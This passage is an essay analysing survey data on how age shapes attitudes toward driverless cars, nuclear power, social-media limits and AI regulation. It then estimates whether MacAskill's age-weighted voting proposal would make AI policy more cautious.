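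Young people are also enthusiastic only in comparison with older people. Among under-30s, 53% wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 16% wanted less, and most were worried. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71% of adults would be uncomfortable riding in one and that few people in any age group would feel comfortable.

Young and old people differ more about today's driverless cars than about future ones. When YouGov asked which would be safer to ride in 50 years from now, 26% of both the youngest and the oldest group chose a driverless car, and about 35% of each chose one driven by an average person. Among people 65 and over, 60% expected driverless cars in 50 years to be safer than those on the road now, compared with 47% of under-30s. That 13-point difference is only just larger than chance would normally produce, but it runs in the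 opposite direction from every difference in the table. Older people's wariness looks like distrust of an immature product. It isn't evidence that they are more pessimistic about where the technology will lead, which is closer to what long-horizon caution means.

### Nuclear power

Whether younger people are more wary of nuclear power than older people depends on the survey question. Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,000 adults in March and asked whether they would favor a nuclear plant in their area. Half of those aged 18 to 34 were in favor, compared with 39% of those 55 and over. If the younger group had 250 respondents and the older group 450, this 11-point gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is probably real but could be small.

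Political party doesn't explain this gap. Young adults lean Democratic, and Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) shows that 59% of Democrats opposed a local plant while 59% of Republicans favored one. If party were all that mattered, young adults would probably have been slightly more opposed than older adults.

The age pattern is different for questions about nuclear power in general. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 61% of Republicans under 30 wanted more nuclear plants, compared with 75% of Republicans 65 and over. The reverse was true for solar farms, which 69% of the youngest Republicans and 53% of the oldest favored. The youngest Republicans were therefore more doubtful than the oldest about nuclear power in particular, not about new energy sources as a whole.

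In another survey, ecoAmerica (2025), a nonprofit that promotes action on climate change, asked about converting retired coal plants to nuclear power "if they could provide cleaner and more reliable energy". The idea appealed to 78% of people 65 and over and 71% of young adults.

Older people may like nuclear power but not want to live near it, which would reconcile these results. Gallup found that 71% of people who wanted more emphasis on nuclear energy favored a local plant, so more than a quarter of its supporters did not. But older people were no more opposed than the young to an AI data center in their area, so they don't simply object to all local construction. Alternatively, the age gap may run in opposite directions in the two parties, with young Democrats much keener on nuclear power than old ones. That would fit Gallup's and Pew's results, but not ecoAmerica's.

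Age also matters less than gender in attitudes toward nuclear power. Pew found that 74% of men and 44% of women favored more nuclear plants, a gap twice as wide as the one between the youngest and oldest Republicans.

### Age limits on social media

*Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026) reports the results of a Pew survey of 9,750 adults in May and June. These are the percentages who supported each measure.

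| Measure | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban for under-16s | 52 | 63 | 57 | 49 | +3 |
| Parental consent for minors | 74 | 86 | 91 | 88 | −14 |
| Age verification for everyone | 66 | 79 | 84 | 80 | −14 |
| Time limits for minors | 68 | 78 | 84 | 81 | −13 |

A majority of under-30s supported each of the four measures, but they were clearly the least supportive age group on the last three. The ban seems to break the pattern because nearly a third of people 65 and over had no opinion on it. Among people with an opinion, 67% of under-30s and 72% of those 65 and over supported the ban. Support was highest among people aged 30 to 49, at 77%.

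Being a parent probably explains some of that peak. Among people with a child under 18, 65% supported the ban, compared with 52% of everyone else. If 55% of those aged 30 to 49 had a child under 18 and almost nobody 65 or over did, this 13-point difference would account for about half of the 14-point gap between the two age groups in the table.

In Britain, the age gap on a ban is wider. The consulting firm Deloitte (2026) found in May that 52% of Generation Z supported one, compared with 77% of Baby Boomers. The pattern doesn't hold across Europe. In a six-country YouGov survey summarized by the think tank the Lisbon Council (2026), young adults in Britain and Germany were more skeptical than other respondents there. But in Spain the oldest were the least supportive, and in Poland only 41% of people aged 55 and over were in favor. If being young made people dislike restrictions on technology,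 it should have had a similar effect in all of these countries.

### What could produce such different gaps?

Familiarity is the most obvious possible explanation for the age gap in comfort, and surveys about driverless cars can partly test it. Bishop reports that 40% of past riders would feel very or extremely comfortable in a driverless car, against 5% of people who had never tried one. Some of that 35-point difference must exist because people who were already comfortable were more willing to ride. But even if the ride itself caused all of it, too few people have taken one to explain much of the age gap. In YouGov's survey, 4% of under-30s and 1% of people 65 and over had ridden in a driverless car, and that 3-point difference would add only about 1 point to the age gap in comfort.

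Other surveys find more riders, with 7% of adults in TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (2026) and 10% in a Gallup poll that James describes in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. Even if 20% of the young and none of the old had taken a ride, experience would explain only 7 points of the age gap. General familiarity with new devices might still matter, but it doesn't explain why young people, who grew up with smartphones, think less of them than their grandparents do.

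How much people stand to gain from a technology is also a poor guide to how cautious they are about it. 47% of people 65 and over told YouGov they definitely would not ride in a self-driving car, compared with 17% of under-30s, even though older people who can no longer drive safely would seem to have the most to gain from one.

Who a restriction affects seems a more promising explanation. In *Children's wellbeing online*, a British government survey of people aged 10 to 21, only 29% supported a full ban on social media for under-16s, far below the level among British adults. (Another 48% chose to allow some platforms, so the contrast is partly due to the options offered.) Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s* (2026) is closer to a real test, because the pollsters kept the same ban but changed whom it would burden. Support among British adults fell from 69% to 50% if the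 ban meant identity checks for everyone in the country. People of all ages evidently find a restriction easier to support when it falls on somebody else.

Views about jobs fit this explanation too. People aged 45 to 64 were the most likely to expect driverless cars to harm the job market (52%), compared with 37% of under-30s and 38% of people 65 and over. Young people's unusual worry about work therefore doesn't extend to every kind of automation. They may see AI as a threat to the jobs they hope to get, and driverless cars as a threat to other people's jobs.

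Memory of accidents, the usual explanation for older people's doubts about nuclear power, does not hold up well as a general account, and neither does the claim that a new generation is behind the rise in support. The Daily Climate's *Nuclear energy gains ground as young Americans shift opinions*, which summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* report, credits a new generation and contrasts younger Democrats with older environmentalists who remember disasters such as Chernobyl. But Republicans who were 65 or over in 2025 were already adults when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and they are more favorable to nuclear power than Republicans born long afterward.

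New generations can't account for most of the rise either. According to Pew Research Center, support for more nuclear plants grew from 43% to 59% between 2020 and 2025. Only about 8% of the adult population turned 18 in that time. Even if all of them supported nuclear power and the people they replaced had all opposed it, support would have risen by only about 8 points. At least half of the increase must be period change, including among people who remember Chernobyl. Memory of the accident may still matter to some people, since 44% of opponents gave safety as their main reason, but Pew's question didn't separate the memory of past accidents from a general sense of danger.

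The role of trust in whoever runs a technology has been tested best for AI, where it explained most of a small age difference in support for slowing development. For other technologies, YouGov's results mainly show that trust depends on the operator. In its technology survey, 74% of adults at least somewhat trusted health care providers to use technology responsibly, compared with 47% for technology companies and 22% for politicians. People could therefore react very differently to the same software depending on whether a hospital or a social media company introduced it.

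### Do people who like a technology want less regulation?

Younger people seem less cautious about driverless cars. In a YouGov survey, each older age group is less enthusiastic about them than the one before it and more in favor of regulation. But other groups in the survey don't follow this pattern.

| Group | Enthusiastic about driverless cars | Want more regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 47% | 53% |
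| 65 and over | 16% | 87% |
| No college degree | 29% | 67% |
| College degree | 38% | 76% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 26% | 65% |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 44% | 74% |

College graduates were more enthusiastic than other people and more likely to want regulation, and both differences are slightly larger than the margin of error. People with high incomes were also more enthusiastic and more likely to want regulation, although the difference in support for regulation is small enough to be chance. Under-30s and people with high incomes were about equally enthusiastic, but their support for regulation differed by 21 points.

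Comparing groups doesn't show whether the same people are enthusiastic and want regulation, since the graduates who want regulation might not be the enthusiastic ones. But if the two shares add up to more than 100%, some people must hold both views. In the high-income group they add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the group, or at least two-fifths of its enthusiasts, must hold both. Among under-30s they add up to exactly 100%, so the enthusiasts and the supporters of regulation could be entirely different people, though this is very unlikely.

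The overlap is larger for technology as a whole. Among people 65 and over, 55% thought technology had been good for society and 75% wanted more regulation of technology companies, so at least 30% must have held both views. That is more than half of those with a positive view. Among under-30s, at least 18% must have held both, which is more than a third of those with a positive view.

For AI, we have direct evidence about individuals. Most people who told Navigator Research they loved AI still wanted more regulation, though the share was somewhat smaller than in the public as a whole.

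Liking a technology probably reduces the demand for rules a little, but it can't explain most of the age gap on driverless cars. Even if being enthusiastic made a person 50 percentage points less likely to want more regulation, which would be a very strong effect, the 31-point difference in enthusiasm between young and old would produce a gap of only about 16 points, less than half of the actual 34. Fear of the cars may explain more, since the age gap in feeling unsafe as a passenger is wider than the gap in enthusiasm.

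### Is AI typical?

In 2021, young Americans were clearly more excited than older ones about AI and more willing to ride in a driverless car. Since then, the age gap in concern about AI has nearly closed, while the gap on driverless cars seems to have lasted. In an earlier poll, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 45 and 79% of those 45 and over were worried about driverless cars. In May 2026, the figures were about 59% and 77%.

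Driverless cars run on AI, so young people evidently don't object to every product that uses it. Many of them do seem to dislike AI that writes, draws and competes for office jobs, which is probably what they think of when a pollster says "artificial intelligence".

Age now makes little difference to approval of AI or support for regulating it, as is true of technology in general. Unlike smartphones and computers, AI has few admirers of any age. Among the technologies compared here, only driverless cars show wide age gaps, so those gaps are a poor basis for predicting young people's attitudes toward the next new technology.

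In its March survey, Gallup asked the same people almost the same question about nuclear plants and AI data centers, which makes it the cleanest comparison. Adults under 35 were twice as likely to favor a nuclear plant in their area as an AI data center (50% against 25%). Among people 55 and over, 39% favored a nuclear plant and 28% a data center. Younger adults were more accepting than older adults of nuclear plants, an older technology with a history of serious accidents, but not of AI data centers.

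## Would giving younger people more weight make AI policy more cautious?

Giving younger people more weight would probably change AI policy very little. If the vote of someone under 28 counted six times as much as the vote of someone 68 or over, the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society would rise by about two percentage points. The share wanting more regulation would stay the same. Age groups hold fairly similar views on most of these questions, and few voters rank AI among their top issues.

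### An argument for each answer

In *Age-Weighted Voting* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill suggested giving younger people more votes. He thought the idea was worth investigating but wasn't yet ready to endorse it. Unborn people can't vote, but generations overlap, so he reasoned that empowering the young would give somewhat more weight to the future. His weights roughly follow remaining life expectancy. People aged 18 to 27 would have six votes each, and each older ten-year group would have one fewer, until people aged 68 and over had one vote each. He considers this fair because everyone's votes would change in the same way over a lifetime.

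Marginal Revolution's *Age-Weighted Voting?* (2019) restated the case in terms of self-interest, arguing that older voters will live with today's policies for less time, which may bias politics toward deficit spending and delay on global warming. MacAskill himself wrote that a longer political horizon "tends to look pretty good" for risks from technologies such as advanced AI and synthetic biology.

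One view is that giving younger people more weight should make AI policy more cautious, because they have more years at stake. In 2023, young Americans were also twice as likely as the oldest Americans to worry that AI would end humanity.

The opposite argument is that young people like technology more, people who like a technology want fewer restraints on it, and so giving the young more weight would make policy less cautious. The Blaze's *Progressives and conservatives have competing visions for technology's future*, a commentary on a poll about the 2024 election, reports that 60% of people aged 18 to 44 expected advances in AI to benefit them personally, and that younger voters were less enthusiastic about strict regulation.

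Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) surveyed 1,496 likely voters under 40. It found that 41% supported giving an advanced AI system control over most public policy decisions, while 49% were opposed. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the survey. Rasmussen Reports didn't interview anyone over 40, so the result can't show that the young are less cautious than the old. Some respondents may also say yes whatever the question. If they made up 12% of the sample, support among the rest would still be 33%.

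### Does liking AI make people want fewer limits?

Polls now disagree about whether young people like AI more than older people do. In Pew's random samples, young people are still slightly more excited about AI but more pessimistic about its effect on society. Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 6,594 people through web panels in March, found more optimists than pessimists among those aged 18 to 34 (47% to 36%) and slightly more pessimists among people 65 and over (44% to 41%). The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which began its survey a few weeks earlier using a probability panel, found that under-30s were the most negative age group.

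Echelon Insights also found that younger voters were more excited about AI, and suggested this might be because they use it more. In July 2025, 56% of adults under 50 had used ChatGPT in the past year, compared with 25% of those over 50.

An experiment gives the best evidence that using AI can reduce support for limits on it. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023, they asked everyone to improve an email, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Afterward, the ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it.

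Because people were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, existing enthusiasm can't explain the difference. The experiment doesn't prove that liking AI lowered support for limits, since using ChatGPT could have changed both opinions separately. It also measured opinions immediately after the tasks, and the effect may wear off.

Even if the effect were permanent, it would be too small to matter much here. Chatbot use is 43 points higher among Americans under 30 than among those 65 and over. If using a chatbot made each person 10 points less likely to want limits, this difference in use would lower young people's support for limits by only about 4 points (0.43 × 10) relative to the oldest group's.

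The Annenberg surveys suggest a similarly weak link. In June and July 2026, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 9% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Yet 63% of heavy users still said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users, a difference within the margin of error of about 9 points. Heavy users were also less likely than non-users to say the government had done too much (6% against 13%), and more likely to be satisfied with the current level of regulation.

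Enthusiasm for AI may make people less supportive of safety rules, but the effect is weak, and young Americans are no longer very enthusiastic about AI. The wide age gaps on safety rules in some polls therefore need another explanation, such as distrust of government.

### Do people with more years ahead want more caution?

In theory, younger people should favor more caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because it might kill everyone but might also cure aging. Waiting for a safer operation makes sense only for patients who can expect to survive the wait. He concludes that, other things equal, old people should prefer an earlier launch, while the young can tolerate longer delays.

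A simplified version of his model shows why. Let m be a person's chance of dying of something else in the next year, P the risk that launching now kills everyone, and P′ the lower risk after another year of safety work. A person's chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits is 1 − P if the launch happens now, and (1 − m)(1 − P′) if it happens in a year. Suppose the extra year cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, so launching now gives everyone a 90% chance. Waiting gives

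- a 25-year-old with m = 0.1% a chance of 0.999 × 0.91, or 90.9%
- an 80-year-old with m = 5% a chance of 0.95 × 0.91, or 86.5%.

The young person should wait and the old person shouldn't.

Older Americans don't seem to favor faster AI development in the hope that it will cure aging. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people 55 and over were less willing than younger adults to let companies develop superhuman AI. Most of them probably don't expect such a cure, so they don't have that reason to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he is 65.

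People also care about their families. According to an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, wanting one's children to have happy lives is a reason to favor delay, while wanting the same for one's parents is a reason to favor speed. Older people are more likely to have children and less likely to have living parents, so concern for family works against the age pattern that self-interest predicts.

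Older voters seem to worry about the young. Blue Rose Research found that 79% of respondents were concerned that young people entering the workforce would find fewer opportunities because of AI. If people under 35 were 28% of the sample, at least 71% of older respondents were concerned, even if every younger respondent was.

### What research on patience and voting shows

MacAskill acknowledged that older people might look further ahead. He credited the philosopher Christian Tarsney with the example of someone voting on their deathbed, who has nothing to gain personally and can be guided only by moral concerns. But he also cited research on referendums in which older voters were less supportive of environmental protection and of spending that benefits other generations.

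Critics of MacAskill's *Age-Weighted Voting* offered evidence against his argument. One listed psychology studies that mostly found older people more willing to wait for a larger reward. MacAskill replied that these studies used delays of a few months, over which impatience matters more than the chance of dying. A 21-year-old may be worse than an older person at waiting a month for $10 but still care more about $100 in 40 years.

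Another critic argued that older people's opposition to expensive projects can reflect experience. Older voters in Stuttgart tended to oppose a new railway station, which researchers attributed to having fewer years left to use it. The project later ran far over budget. Older people's wariness of AI could similarly come from having heard many promises about technology. If so, giving their views less weight would remove some useful skepticism.

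The philosopher Tyler John gives the most thorough reply in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* He reviews studies of how steeply people discount future rewards and finds no consistent relationship with age. Some studies find that older people discount more, about as many find that they discount less, and a few find no difference. The three studies with delays of at least ten years are inconclusive.

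John also looks at policy choices, which are closer to the question about AI. In a study of 305 Swiss referendums, a 20-year-old was 10% more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment. Most of the other issues, such as schools and unemployment benefits, concerned what people needed at their current stage of life, so votes on them are weak evidence of how far ahead voters look.

In an American experiment that John describes, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and J. Scott Matthews asked 1,213 people about a reform of Social Security, the public pension system. The reform would raise taxes and cut benefits for either 5 or 40 years to prevent much larger tax rises and cuts afterward. Age made no discernible difference to support, which depended on whether people believed the reform would work and trusted future leaders to keep to it. The same could well be true of AI, since most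 Americans of every age doubt that government policy will ensure it is used appropriately. Making rules more credible might therefore do more to encourage long-term caution than changing who votes.

In the discussion of MacAskill's proposal, a commenter described one study of about 500 people that does support him. It asked, for example, whether it was better to save one person now or as many as a million people 500 years from now. Older participants gave much less moral weight to the future. This comes closer to measuring concern for distant generations than anything in the AI polls. But the commenter gave no figures, and another participant warned that answers to such questions depend heavily on how researchers ask them.

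### How far would the totals move?

The effect of reweighting on public opinion is easy to calculate. If w is an age group's voting weight, p its share of the population and s the share of the group holding a view, the weighted total is

S = Σ(w·p·s) / Σ(w·p)

The numerator adds up the weighted votes for the view, and the denominator adds up all the weighted votes. If every group has the same weight, S is the ordinary poll result.

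MacAskill's ten-year groups don't match the pollsters' brackets, so each weight below is an average across the ages in a bracket. For example, ten of the twelve ages from 18 to 29 have a weight of 6 and the other two have a weight of 5, so the bracket's weight is 5.8. The population shares are approximate.

| Age | Weight (w) | Share of adults (p) | Share of votes after weighting | Expect AI to harm society, 2026 | Concerned AI will end humanity, 2023 |
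| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 5.8 | 20% | 33% | 48% | 60% |
| 30–49 | 4.3 | 34% | 42% | 39% | about 47% |
| 50–64 | 2.5 | 24% | 17% | 38% | about 47% |
| 65+ | 1.2 | 22% | 8% | 35% | 30% |

The figures on harm come from Gottfried and colleagues. With equal votes, the total is 39.7%, matching the 40% they published. With MacAskill's weights, it is

(5.8 × 0.20 × 48 + 4.3 × 0.34 × 39 + 2.5 × 0.24 × 38 + 1.2 × 0.22 × 35) / (5.8 × 0.20 + 4.3 × 0.34 + 2.5 × 0.24 + 1.2 × 0.22) = 144.7 / 3.49 = 41.5%

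The large shift in voting power moves the total by less than two points. No weighting by age could move it past 48%, which would be the total if only people under 30 could vote.

The age gap in concern about extinction was 30 points in 2023, more than twice as wide. YouGov gave exact figures only for the youngest and oldest groups, but the 46% total implies that about 47% of people in between were concerned. If that share was the same across the middle ages, weighting raises the total from 46% to 50%. If concern instead fell steadily with age, with 52% of people aged 30 to 49 and about 40% of those aged 50 to 64 concerned, the total rises to 51%. Even with a gap this wide, weighting adds only 4 or 5 points.

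Giving younger people more weight either leaves support for cautious AI policy unchanged or lowers it slightly. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and the weighted total is also 68%. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, which had some of the widest age gaps on policy, the weights lower support for a bill requiring safety tests from about 68% to 62%. That change is larger than the one in expected harm, but a comfortable majority would still support the bill. The drop may also be overstated, because the poll's young respondents were probably more relaxed about AI than young Americans in general.

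MacAskill's proposed weights would lower the age of the median American voter from 55 to 40, so he thinks critics should compare 40-year-olds with 55-year-olds instead of 20-year-olds with 60-year-olds. That comparison shows little difference on AI, since the two middle age groups in the table differ by only one point on harm to society.

Higher turnout among young people would shift voting power without a change in the law, but by less than MacAskill's proposal. The University of Bath's *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy* cites an estimate that Britons 65 and over were almost twice as likely to vote as those under 25 in the 2024 general election. Closing that gap would roughly double young people's weight relative to the oldest, while MacAskill's proposal would multiply it by nearly five. *Too old to vote?*, an analysis based on democratic theory, concludes that age-weighted voting would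 be nearly impossible to apply and wouldn't work reliably across different political systems.

The calculation assumes that people's opinions stay the same when the weight of their votes changes, which may be wrong. One critic of MacAskill's proposal predicted that politicians would court the young with promises such as student debt forgiveness. Another cited evidence that weighting votes to reflect people's interests can make people vote more selfishly. On AI, politicians might find it easier to win young voters by promising to protect entry-level jobs than by promising to test powerful models.

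### Are young people worried about the long run?

Much of what young Americans fear from AI would happen within their lifetimes. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026) asks about jobs over the next 20 years, by the end of which today's 25-year-olds will be 45. In 2023, under-30s differed from older people mainly in being more likely to expect humanity to end within a decade.

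The Annenberg surveys asked about AI's impact on 13 areas over the next ten years. The age gap in the share expecting harm was widest for the environment and household utility costs. This table compares those two areas with jobs and privacy, and the last column leaves out people who weren't sure.

| Percentage expecting a negative impact | 18–29 | 65+ | Age gap | Gap among those with a view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
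| Environmental protection | 67 | 35 | +32 | +25 |
| Household utility costs | 53 | 25 | +28 | +31 |
| Employment and jobs | 69 | 50 | +19 | +16 |
| Privacy and data security | 72 | 64 | +8 | +5 |

The surveys don't show whether young people are especially concerned about later generations. Worry about electricity bills is about the near future. Worry about the environment is the most likely to reflect concern for later generations, because carbon emissions will affect people for centuries. But the question covered only ten years, and some respondents may have been thinking of a data center using up local water.

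Perhaps it doesn't matter why people want caution. A 25-year-old who supports safety tests because she wants to live to 85 supports the same rule as someone who wants to protect people born in 2200. MacAskill makes a monetary version of this argument. American policymakers value preventing one death at $3 million or more. At $3 million, 350 million Americans should be willing to pay 350 million × $3 million × 0.001, or about $1 trillion, to lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation counts only their own lives, so if it is right, self-interest over a few decades is enough to justify this much caution without any concern for the distant future.

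This reply works for a catastrophe that could happen soon, since the same precautions would protect the living and the unborn. It doesn't work for harms that would begin after today's young people are dead, and it works less well for jobs. Retraining programs and guaranteed jobs could help young workers without making a dangerous AI system any safer. In the British experiment, Haslberger and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT were more supportive of government-provided training but less supportive of limits on AI. Opposing a local data center might only move it to another town. But a general slowdown in AI development would give both workers and safety researchers more time.

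John instead proposes giving young people an explicit duty to look ahead. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens under 40 would advise the government. Thirty years later, a new assembly would judge the effects of that advice and set the earlier members' pension bonuses accordingly. The members have to be young so that they live long enough to receive the bonuses. The new assembly would also want to please the one that judges it 30 years later, which is meant to make each assembly look more than 30 years ahead. For AI, though, a later assembly would find it hard to judge whether a precaution had prevented a disaster or had never been necessary.

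### How much does AI matter to voters?

Opinions about AI affect elections only if people vote on them, and so far few do. In *The Argument*'s poll from May and June 2026, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

That leaves only about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. They are about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 / 27), compared with 5 or 6% of all other voters who put AI in their top two (4 / 73). People who believed that AI will probably end humanity were therefore hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading political issue. They may feel that politicians can't do anything about the threat, or they may not believe in it in the way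 they believe that rent is too high.

Jain doesn't break these figures down by age, but even a large age difference would have little effect when the overall share is this low. If 12% of under-30s and 4.5% of everyone else put AI in their top two, MacAskill's weights would raise the total only from 6% to 7%.

AI risk could quickly become more important to voters. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened. Yank-Jacobs worries that a similar change for AI would take a crisis.

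If the crisis were a collapse in entry-level hiring, young people would probably feel it first, and giving them more weight would speed up a political response, though mainly on jobs. Pressure for regulation in general currently comes more from older voters, who were more likely than young voters to call it urgent in Fox News' May poll. As long as that holds, giving young voters more weight could slightly weaken demand for new rules.
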